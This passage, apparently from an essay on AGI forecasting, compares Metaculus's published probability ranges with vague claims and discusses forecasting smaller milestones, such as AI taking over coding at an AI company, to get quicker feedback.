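Even so, a public range is much better than "AGI could come sooner than we think". Metaculus forecasters give AGI a one-in-four chance of arriving by March 2028, an even chance by November 2030 and a one-in-four chance of not arriving by October 2036. Readers can see how uncertain the forecast is, and anyone who disagrees can say whether it is too early or too late and enter their own. Old forecasts also remain available, so if AGI arrives in 2030, readers will still be able to see that in 2020 the crowd expected a wait of about fifty years.

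Forecasters can also get feedback sooner by predicting smaller steps. Lee compares the State of AI Report's "AGI 2027", which has a date but no definition, with a forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group estimates when AI will be able to take over the coding at an AI company, and updates that estimate every quarter. Llaneras's FrontierMath question also covered a smaller step, over one year. Such feedback seems to help, since Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his early mistakes at the end of 2025. It would help less with deciding whether a system that passes a list of tests is AGI, because people can agree on every test result and still disagree about that.
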